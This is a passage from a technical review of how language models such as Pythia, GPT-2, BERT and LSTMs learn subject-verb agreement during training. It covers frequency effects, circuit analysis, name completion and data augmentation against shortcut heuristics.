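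Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same surprisal at two points in training by different internal strategies, so surprisal cannot show which strategy the model is using.

### Verbs that the tokenizer splits

Before training, a program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. Common words are usually one token, while rarer words consist of several. The Pythia tokenizer keeps "admire" whole but splits "admires" into two pieces. The probability of the singular form is then a product:

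P(admires) = P(first piece | context) × P(second piece | context and first piece).

For verbs split into several tokens, the models pass through the same phases, but generally later, and accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor falls less. Michaelov and Arnett attribute the delay to the distance from the noun. The noun is one token before a single-token verb but two tokens before the second piece of "admires". Connecting that piece to the noun therefore requires three-token statistics, which models learn later than two-token statistics.

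Rarity could also explain the delay. Tokenizers tend to split less common words, and Chang and colleagues found that a token's frequency alone accounts for 76% of the variation in when a model learns it. A token's position within its word had only a tiny effect on when it was learned. Comparing split and unsplit verbs of equal frequency would help separate the two explanations.

The scoring method affects these verbs too. Suppose a model gives "admire" a probability of 0.01 and gives the two pieces of "admires" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. The product for "admires" is 0.005, so the plural scores higher. Some researchers instead average the log probabilities over the tokens, so that words with more tokens are not at a disadvantage. The averages are then −4.6 for "admire" and −2.6 for "admires", so the singular scores higher. Michaelov and Arnett tried this correction and found it too strong,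 because after the early part of training the singular form had the higher average in every case.

### What the last phase leaves open

Short *n*-grams cannot explain the improvement on sentences with attractors. After "The athletes near the bike", a trigram model predicts the verb from "the bike" alone. A 5-gram model's context would include "athletes", but the string "athletes near the bike know" is unlikely to occur in the training text, so the model would have to use a shorter string without the subject.

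This does not prove that the models have learned the subject rule. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models behave strictly like *n*-gram models or have a more general ability to use increasingly long contexts. They describe the whole process as learning agreement patterns over longer and longer distances. They call their study exploratory because it began without specific predictions, and they note that it covers only English sentences with attractors in prepositional phrases.

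Their sentences also allow another shortcut, making the verb agree with the first noun. The first noun is the subject in all six conditions, as in "The athletes near the bike", so a model with the first-noun rule would score 100%, just like a model with the subject rule. Telling the two rules apart requires sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, such as "By the climbers the driver hunts".

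### GPT-2 and the order in which children learn

If models learn easy constructions before hard ones, the order in which they learn them can be compared with the order in which children do. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia articles, varying only the random seed. Every 100 steps, they gave each model 96 tests of minimal pairs. By the end of training, every model scored above 50% on 64 of these tests.

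Evanson and colleagues defined the acquisition time of a test as the number of steps a model needs to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. They ranked the tests by this time for each model and found that the models learned in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between the rankings of two models.

For the comparison with children, Evanson and colleagues used an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and just under six years old. That study divided constructions into three stages by when they appeared in the children's speech. Evanson and colleagues matched one construction from each stage with an agreement test.

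| Stage | What the children said | What the models were tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and a verb | Agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words like "what" | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses | Agreement across an object relative clause |

Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three tests in the same order as children go through the corresponding stages. Three tests have six possible orders, so about eight of the 48 models would match the children if each model's order were random. But the models are not independent evidence about children, because they share a design and a training text and mostly learn in the same order. If they all had one common order, it would match the children's by chance one time in six. The tasks also differ, since the children had to produce a construction and the models only had to choose a verb form.

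Evanson and colleagues then split the sentences by whether the attractor had the same number as the subject. ("Attractor" here includes nouns of either number.) For agreement across an object relative clause, the models never did better than chance when the numbers differed. Their above-chance average came entirely from sentences in which the numbers matched.

In questions, the models only just reached chance level on the mismatching sentences. This result is hard to reconcile with Evanson and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned the syntax of the first two stages.

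The criterion for success was also lenient. In the comparison with children, a test counted as learned once accuracy exceeded 55%. A model that got 80% of matching sentences and 35% of mismatching ones right would average 57.5% and pass.

The first-noun rule does not explain these failures. In sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", the first noun is the subject of the last verb, so a model following the rule would have been right whether or not the other noun matched.

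The GPT-2 models also began with a bias towards plural verbs. Their accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at the start of training and then dropped, while their accuracy on singular verbs dropped first and then rose. This resembles the Pythia models' early preference for forms like "know". The GPT-2 models lost the bias in simple sentences but kept it throughout training in questions and relative clauses.

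The small amount of training text may be one reason for these failures. A public GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored above 75% on the mismatching sentences. It was also larger, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra text.

Evanson and colleagues found that agreement in simple sentences had one of the latest acquisition times of their tests, which seems to contradict the match with children. The reason is probably that a test counts as acquired when a model reaches 90% of its final accuracy on it. If a model ends at 52% on a test, it has "acquired" the test at 47%, which it may reach before it has learned anything, while on a test where it ends at 100%, it has to reach 90%. A test that models eventually do well on can therefore appear to be learned late.

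They also asked whether the models learned one skill after another or all of them at once. They divided the 64 tests into early, middle and late groups. The groups improved at different rates, but 95% of the tests in all three were improving within the first 300 steps, so the models apparently did not need to learn the easier constructions before starting on the harder ones.

### A stable order across architectures

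In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) compared models of different designs on BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 minimal pairs each. Some of the tests cover subject-verb agreement. They measured how similar two checkpoints are by the correlation between their accuracies on the 67 tests. A high correlation means that the same tests are easy or hard for both, even if one is more accurate overall.

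Four small GPT-2 models with different random seeds already had very similar lists after 10,000 steps, when they still predicted text poorly. Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so Choshen and colleagues compared them at points where they predicted text equally well. At these points, the correlation between two sizes of GPT-2 stayed above 0.9. The small model's list also correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with the lists of finished models from other groups, including an LSTM. Training on different text lowered the correlations early on, but the effect shrank over time.

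Similarity was generally greatest when two neural models had about the same average accuracy, so a weaker model resembles an earlier checkpoint of a stronger one. This did not hold for five-word *n*-gram models, whose lists of accuracies could differ considerably from that of a neural model with the same average. Neural models therefore do not become *n*-gram models during the period when they resemble them.

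Choshen and colleagues also looked for the influence of word frequency early in training. A unigram model, which uses word frequency but not context, got every pair right on seven of the 67 tests, 98.1% right on another and none right on eight. The small GPT-2 did well from the start on six of the eight tests where the unigram model scored at least 98.1%. On three of the eight tests where the unigram model scored 0%, GPT-2 also began at 0% and later improved. But it did well from the start on another four of those tests, so word frequency cannot have determined all its early answers.

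Two further comparison models were versions of GPT-2 that received the preceding words without their order, one using all of them and the other only the last five. Early in training, the ordinary GPT-2 resembled both of these more than it resembled any *n*-gram model. Later the *n*-gram models, which use word order, became the better match. This complicates the sequence of one-word, two-word and three-word statistics, since at first the models seem to use which words are present more than where they stand. But that strategy would not make the last noun more important than the subject, so the second phase in Pythia requires some use of order.

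Models may learn constructions in a stable order and still change the rule they use for each one, and some accuracies fell during training. Choshen and colleagues looked at several of these cases and found tests that an *n*-gram model can pass with a simple preference, such as always choosing "he" or "she" over "himself" or "herself". A model can start with a perfect score on such a test and lose it as it stops relying on the preference.

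### Verb frequency after training

The preference for common words weakens after the first phase but does not disappear. Michaelov and colleagues found that, even late in training, models give frequent words a higher probability than five-word statistics would predict. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) shows how this preference affects agreement in fully trained BERT models.

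They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so they would know how often it had seen each word. They then tested it on natural sentences and on nonsense sentences made by putting random nouns and verbs into real sentence frames. The next table gives error rates in per cent for BERT and two simple rules. "Seen" means that the subject and verb occurred together in at least one training sentence.

| | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonsense, seen | Nonsense, unseen |
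|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the more frequent subject-verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT does only slightly worse on unseen pairs, so it has not simply memorized which verbs go with which subjects. But its errors depend heavily on how common each verb form is. On the nonsense sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong form, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. In the second case, BERT chose the more common form more often than the form that agreed with the subject.

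Common verbs may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency, so Wei and colleagues manipulated frequency directly. They chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, put back a set number and retrained BERT. In one series, each verb had equal numbers of singular and plural examples, from 1 to 10,000 of each, and the error rate fell steadily as the number grew. In another series, they held the count of one form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the count of the other. BERT made more errors on the form with the fixed count as the other form became more common.

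The two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from BERT's internal representations whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb and whether a given verb is singular or plural. When a verb was rare in both forms, the classifiers' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. BERT may therefore have learned the agreement rule but not whether the rare verb form is singular or plural. It needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn this.

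When one verb form was much more common than the other, the classifier could identify the number of the rarer form as well as before, but BERT tended to choose the common one. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether BERT had learned the rule but frequency overrode it, or had not learned the rule.

### Word pairs as a clue to the subject

In natural text, a model can learn the subject rule from sentences with attractors. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, asked whether a model could learn the rule without such sentences. Their idea is that a verb often appears with certain subjects. "Bark" appears with "dog" more often than with "couch", so in "the dog on the couch barks", the verb probably belongs with "dog". After many such cases, a learner might notice where in the sentence the related noun appears.

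They trained small transformers on artificial sentences such as "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so three rules always gave the right verb form: agree with the subject, agree with the most recent noun and agree with the first noun. What varied between the training sets was how strongly a verb was tied to particular subjects. The probability of a verb's *r*th most common subject was

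P(*r*) = *K* / *r*^*α*,

where *K* makes the probabilities add up to 1. When *α* is 0, all the permitted subjects are equally likely, and when it is large, one subject dominates.

Each test sentence had one noun before the subject and another between the subject and the verb. In the hardest condition, both differed in number from the subject, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", and the verb had never appeared with any of the three nouns. The table gives the results at three values of *α*. The shares in the second column follow from the formula, with 30 permitted subjects for each verb.

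| *α* | Share of the most common subject | Familiar pairs, other nouns differ | New pairs, other nouns match | New pairs, other nouns differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | poor | good | poor |
| 1.4 | 41% | good | good | nearly perfect |
| 3 | 83% | nearly perfect | weaker | poor |

With *α* at 0, the models could recognize singular and plural words but could not identify which noun was the subject. With *α* at 3, they learned particular pairs and did not extend the rule to new ones. They identified the subject and extended the rule to new pairs only when *α* was between these values.

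The success at 1.4 can be reconciled with the two-weight model, in which a shortcut without counterexamples never loses its lead, because a language model has to predict the whole verb, not just its number. The subject helps to predict whether the verb is "sings" or "hunts", and the other nouns help much less. A model that finds the subject therefore has a lower loss, even though the training sentences contain no counterexample to the nearest-noun rule.

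The hardest condition separates the subject rule from the other two rules. The most recent noun and the first noun have the same number in these sentences, so the other two rules give the same wrong verb, and a model that fails could be using either one.

Hobbs and McCoy also measured how strongly verbs and subjects go together in 4.7 million utterances that adults addressed to English-speaking children. For the 100 most frequent verbs, the best-fitting *α* was 1.43, almost the value at which the models did best. They do not draw strong conclusions from this match because their artificial language has only 40 nouns and 40 verbs and differs from real speech in many other ways. They also note that both children and neural networks trained on child-directed language make attraction errors, so a favourable *α* evidently does not guarantee the subject rule.

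## What changes inside the network as agreement is learned

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model that improves at agreement has replaced one rule with another. Yao and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the network that produce the right verb and followed them through training in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each input token, and attention heads and neurons in every layer update it. An attention head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, collects information mainly from the tokens with high weights, and adds it to the current token's list. A neuron works on one token at a time. It computes a single number, its activation, from that token's list and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to the activation. Pythia-1B has 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons, and Pythia-410M has 384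 heads and about 98,000 neurons.

A circuit is the set of parts in a network that together produce one behaviour. In "The guard near the doctors", a circuit for agreement has to represent that "guard" is singular, move this information to "doctors", where the model predicts the next word, and make "is" more probable than "are". Only attention heads can move information between tokens, because a neuron's input comes from only one token's list of numbers.

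### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measure how strongly a model prefers the correct verb by what they call the agreement gap:

gap = average of ln(P(correct verb) / P(wrong verb)).

At the end of training, Pythia-1B's gap was 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. If the subject changes from "guard" to "guards" but "is" still counts as the correct verb, the gap becomes −3.48.

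To test whether a part is necessary, the researchers replace its activation with its average over many sentences, so that it no longer carries information about the current one. To test whether it is sufficient, they replace its activation with the value it has in the other sentence of the minimal pair, where the subject has the other number. Then

necessity = (gap − gap with average activation) / gap

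sufficiency = (gap − gap with swapped activation) / (gap − gap for the other sentence).

A necessity of 100% means removing the part's information leaves the model with no preference. A sufficiency of 100% means changing the part alone has the same effect as changing the subject's number in the sentence. For one set of parts in Pythia-1B, averaging lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping lowered it to −2.29, a sufficiency of (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

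Both tests become unreliable when a model has hardly any preference, because they divide by a gap close to zero. The researchers therefore start ranking heads at step 1,000, after the phase in which Michaelov and Arnett found that the nearest noun influenced the verb.

### Accuracy before and after step 2,000

On a test of 192 minimal pairs, scored by pair, accuracy was still below 2% at step 512 because the models always preferred the singular. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten Pythia-410M runs scored between 88.5% and 100%, with a median of 96.9%.

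Accuracy then fell slightly. The median for the 410M runs was 91.7% at the end of training, and Pythia-1B fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, or from two failed pairs to ten. Yao and colleagues have no explanation for the decline. They note that Pythia-1B's errors at the last checkpoint are on sentences with attractors, but this may not be true of the 410M runs. On similar sentences, Michaelov and Arnett saw accuracy improve until the end of training, so the decline may depend on the choice of nouns and verbs.

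### Fewer neurons

Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how much the gap would change if the activation changed slightly. They ranked the neurons by this estimate and applied the two tests to those at the top. The next table shows roughly how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both tests. The medians are based on the counts for the individual runs.

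| Training step | Pythia-410M, median of ten runs | Pythia-410M, lowest and highest | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 473 | 345–766 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 154 | 68–357 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 29–349 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 20 | 14–178 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 9–58 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 22 | 6–255 | 31 |

Most of the decline comes after the models have learned agreement. The later sets consist largely of neurons from the earlier ones. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end.

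A check in Pythia-1B that pooled neurons from several positions gave a similar result, which suggests that the lower count at the subject doesn't just reflect a shift to neurons at other words. The check measured how much a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the effect of the attention heads alone. The top 16 neurons accounted for 12% of that gain in necessity at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training.

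Two of the 410M runs had sudden jumps in their training loss, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, and their sets of neurons changed almost completely. In the first run, none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end, although the jump had not affected its accuracy on agreement. The second run lost much of its accuracy and had to relearn agreement. It ended with 255 neurons, including only one of the 35 from step 50,000. Yao and colleagues suggest that this run had too little training left to shrink its circuit again. That is plausible, because its circuit had also shrunk slowly the first time, with 160 neurons still in the set at step 18,000.

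### Different heads

The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb also changed. The next table gives the lower of the two test scores, in per cent, for the three main heads in Pythia-1B. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
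| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The neurons changed along with the heads. Early on, the most important neurons affected the verb mainly through head 7 of layer 15. Later, most of them worked through head 7 of layer 13.

The move to an earlier layer gives the network more opportunity to process the information. In Pythia, the heads and neurons of a layer run in parallel, so no neuron can use the output of a head in the last layer. Two layers of neurons can still use the output of a head in layer 13.

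Not all the runs showed this move. Between step 2,000 and the end, the leading head changed in six of the ten 410M runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The other four runs had the same leading head at both points. The set of the top three heads changed in every run.

### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues then looked for a small circuit in the last Pythia-1B checkpoint. They started with head 7 of layer 13 and 21 neurons, some of them picked by hand, and removed three neurons that made almost no difference. The remaining 18 neurons and the head are the set of parts in the example above, with 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency. The head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, reached only 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency.

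Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject. They are strongly active for plural nouns and close to zero for singular nouns and non-nouns, so singular is the circuit's default. The head carries this information to the last word before the verb. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output has about as much effect as the whole output. At the last word, three neurons raise the probability of the correct verb form and five lower it. Averaging out those five raises the gap between the correct and incorrect forms by about 25%.

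The researchers found the circuit with one type of sentence and then tested it on others.

| Sentence up to the verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with new subjects and new verbs. It fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model itself still chose the right verb in those sentences, so it must use other neurons after an adverb.

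One of these variations helps to rule out the first-noun rule, which Michaelov and Arnett's sentences could not do. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office". The places in these phrases were all singular, so a model using the first-noun rule would choose the singular verb whether the subject was "guard" or "guards". Pythia-1B's gap changed from 4.33 to −4.31 when the subject's number changed, so the model was following the subject. It could still be using a narrower shortcut, such as agreeing with the first noun that refers to a person.

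The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. Head 2 of layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they made several judgment calls in choosing the circuit's parts.

### Agreement circuits in Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already looked for agreement circuits in a fully trained model, Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. One might stand for plural nouns, for example.

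Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour on agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The nodes are features plus error terms for whatever the dictionary misses. The model performed much worse without the error terms, so some of them matter a great deal.

The 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and the 18 in Pythia-1B come from different tests, so they do not show that the larger model has a smaller circuit. From the third layer on, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Yao and colleagues used a less demanding test, changing only the circuit and letting the rest of the network run normally.

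Marks and colleagues examined in detail a circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". It has two pathways. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the subject's number to the end of that phrase. The circuit overlaps considerably with the one for prepositional phrases but less with the one for simple sentences. It contains 86 nodes and accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour, so the model may also use other methods.

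Pythia-1B developed something similar to the second pathway late in training. Yao and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test on head 7 of layer 13, changing only the information the head takes from one word. When that word was the preposition, the score rose from under 1% at step 5,000 to 18% at the end of training. The final score for the subject was 38%. By then, the model was apparently storing some of the information about the subject's number at the preposition.

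### A new rule or a more compact circuit

Pythia-1B already got 99% of the minimal pairs right at step 2,000, when its circuit was at its largest. A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get every pair wrong, so the changes after step 2,000 cannot be a switch from that rule to agreement with the subject.

The earlier and later sets of neurons overlap, which suggests that the models compressed an existing solution, but compression does not explain why different attention heads became involved or why the preposition's role grew. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of Pythia by Tigges and colleagues (2024), which found that a circuit's general procedure stays the same during training while its parts change. That description fits these results better than compression alone.

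Yao and colleagues compare the process to grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later develops a sparser solution that also works on new examples. The comparison is incomplete, because accuracy on new examples rises sharply in grokking, whereas accuracy fell slightly here. They tested other types of sentence only at the last checkpoint, so we don't know whether the later circuit is more general than the earlier one. The early circuit might even have matched the verb to the first noun, since the subject is the first noun in every sentence used to trace the circuit through training. Testing the step-2,000 checkpoint on sentences like "At the office, the guard near the doctors" would settle this.

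### Name completion: copying first, suppression later

In another task, Pythia models clearly do learn a misleading rule first and a correction later. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave the models unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", but early in training the models prefer "John", the name that occurs twice.

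Pythia-160M's accuracy in choosing between the two names began near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling over the same period, so the drop was specific to this task. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other 160M runs, with an average low of 27.7%.

Dahiya and Blondin found a group of attention heads that promote the repeated name. At the low point, the repeated name was about twice as probable as the correct one, but replacing the output of these heads with an average shifted the preference towards the correct name. When the researchers changed the information that the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, the heads promoted the substituted name instead, so the heads must copy whatever name appears there.

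In the finished model, another head lowers the probability of the repeated name. When accuracy was lowest, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name. A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and accuracy was recovering. To test the head's role, the researchers copied its final weights into the checkpoint from step 2,000 and left everything else, including the copying heads, unchanged. This raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. The same procedure closed 35% of the distance between the early and final preference in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

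A small experiment with artificial data suggests why copying might come first. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the sequences, the correct output was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the correct output was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions initially fell below chance, much as it does on the counterexamples in the two-weight model. They leave open whether this explains the order in Pythia.

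In name completion, replacing the state at the second mention of the repeated name helped early in training but hurt later, because the finished model uses that mention to determine which name to suppress. They also checked for a similar reversal in agreement by replacing the model's internal state at the attractor with the state from a matched control sentence. This moved their score towards the correct verb by 0.020 at step 256 and by 0.022 at the end of training, and the effect was positive at every checkpoint tested in between.

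An attractor never becomes useful in this way, because its number always matches the wrong verb form. The lack of a reversal is therefore not evidence against an early nearest-noun phase, which should instead make the effect large at first and small later. The effect was small throughout, so the check does not support such a phase. However, the first checkpoint was step 256, and the effect may have been small at that point only because the model still gave both verb forms low probabilities.

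### Attention to syntax in BERT

Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one. They did not test this idea, which would require interfering with the early circuit during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) used this kind of intervention to study how BERT learns grammar.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. One may link adjectives to their nouns, and another verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times from different random starts and measured how well attention matched the grammatical links in a set of parsed newspaper texts. In every run, the match rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of grammar tests that Choshen and colleagues used, began to climb sharply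 soon afterwards.

The complexity of BERT's representations fell during most of training but rose between these two events. One measure of this complexity was intrinsic dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe the representations. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, used the same measure on three sizes of Pythia and found an abrupt change at about step 1,000, when scores on a range of language and reasoning tasks began to rise. Pythia learns agreement at about the same time, but the measure describes the representations as a whole, so the change cannot be tied to the agreement circuit.

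To test whether BERT needs this attention pattern to learn grammar, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The next table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned the models.

| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
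|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

With the penalty in place throughout training, neither the rise in attention to syntax nor the later jump in BLiMP accuracy clearly appeared. Worse language modeling alone doesn't explain the lower BLiMP score, because the models trained with the reward had an even higher loss and scored as well as ordinary BERT. But the models trained with the penalty still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so BERT can learn part of what BLiMP tests in other ways. BLiMP also covers much more than agreement, so the average doesn't show how agreement was affected.

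Penalizing the attention pattern for only the first 3,000 steps made it appear earlier and more strongly afterwards. The loss was also slightly lower than in ordinary training, but the difference was not significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues see this as simplicity bias, in which attention to syntax is the simple strategy that keeps the network from learning other useful patterns.

Training with the penalty produced its own sudden drop in the loss at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy. When they removed the penalty well after this drop, attention to syntax no longer rose abruptly. Removing it during the drop produced the worst models. The pattern was the same when they compared all the models exactly 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so a shorter period of normal training does not explain it.

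## Training models out of the shortcuts

Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI by adding more to the training data and giving more weight to existing ones.

### Thirty thousand added pairs

McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates, none of them in the test set. They added these to MNLI and retrained their four models. The models then did very well on HANS, except for DA on constructions that depend on word order.

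Accuracy on MNLI itself rose slightly for BERT (84.1% to 84.4%) and ESIM (77.3% to 77.6%), but fell for SPINN (67.0% to 63.9%) and DA (72.4% to 66.0%). DA cannot distinguish the new counterexamples from entailed pairs with the same words, so it may have come to rely less on overlap even where overlap gives the right answer.

To test whether the models had only memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on them. BERT did well on the missing templates with adverbs, which require it to treat "certainly" and "probably" differently. But when they left out the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", BERT scored 0% on them, down from at least 98% without any added data.

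The added data still contained passives that were not entailed, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. The added data replaced one shortcut with another. Avoiding this requires examples of each construction with both labels.

The benefits extended beyond HANS. On a test that swaps the two animals in sentences like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the added pairs improved BERT's accuracy greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect the gains differed because most HANS sentences are short.

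### A few hundred altered sentences

Min and colleagues used far fewer pairs and made them from MNLI sentences. They swapped the subject and object of a hypothesis, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They then used the original sentence as the premise and the altered one as a hypothesis that does not follow from it.

They fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each of three amounts of added data. The table gives percentage accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

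| HANS construction | No added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not entailed** | | | | |
| Swapped subject and object | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunctions | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| **Entailed** | | | | |
| Prepositional phrases | 100 | 98 | 85 | 86 |
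| Relative clauses, clause dropped | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| Relative clauses, clause extracted | 98 | 94 | 74 | 76 |
| Conjunctions | 83 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Passives | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |

Adding about 400 pairs, or 0.1% of the training set, was enough for a perfect score on examples with swapped subjects and objects, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The added pairs had to show which changes in word order matter, because pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help.

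The choice of premise also mattered. When Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise ("There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection"), 1,215 pairs raised accuracy on all the lexical-overlap counterexamples to only 44%, compared with 73% for the pairs described above. Many of the pairs with MNLI premises were probably not counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, because an MNLI premise often lacks some of the hypothesis's words.

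Accuracy on the entailed half of the lexical-overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%. Overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%, partly because accuracy improved much less on the subsequence and constituent counterexamples than on the lexical-overlap ones.

The results for passives suggest that BERT also learned a new surface rule. With 1,215 added pairs, it answered "non-entailment" for 33% of the entailed passives but only 13% of the non-entailed ones. The entailed passives reverse the order of the two nouns, as the added pairs do, while the non-entailed passives keep it. A rule that reversed nouns mean no entailment would produce this pattern. BERT must have learned something else too, because accuracy also rose on conjunctions, where the nouns stay in the same order, as in the pair "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists".

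### Agreement training without easy sentences

For agreement, researchers can remove the examples that support the nearest-noun rule instead of adding counterexamples. Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020) did this in *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well?*, drawing two training sets of 97,842 sentences each from the 2016 study's Wikipedia sentences. In one set, 93% of the sentences had no attractor, as in ordinary text, while every sentence in the other had at least one.

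They trained an LSTM and three other recurrent networks on each set, both as language models and as classifiers that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in per cent by the number of attractors in the test sentence.

| Task | Training sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Natural mix | 98 | 91 | 84 | 78 |
| Language model | Attractors only | 89 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
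| Classifier | Natural mix | 97 | 93 | 87 | 82 |
| Classifier | Attractors only | 60 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

Training on hard sentences nearly eliminated attraction errors, but the networks then failed on easier sentences absent from training. The classifier scored 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a natural mix of sentences, the language model trained on sentences with attractors would score about 90% overall, compared with 97% for the ordinary one. A network designed to favour tree-like structure outperformed the LSTM by a few points at most.

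Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a surface rule suited to their training sentences. The rule was more complicated than "choose the number opposite to the nearest noun", because over 30% of the intervening nouns in those sentences had the same number as the subject. Another possible rule, "agree with the first noun", would help explain why the LSTM language model's accuracy fell from 79% to 63% on verbs inside an object relative clause, where the subject is the second noun. But it cannot explain a fall from 99% to 86% on sentences like "The author laughs", which have only one noun. Some of the loss may be because such sentences were unfamiliar to the networks.

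### Penalizing text from a trigram model

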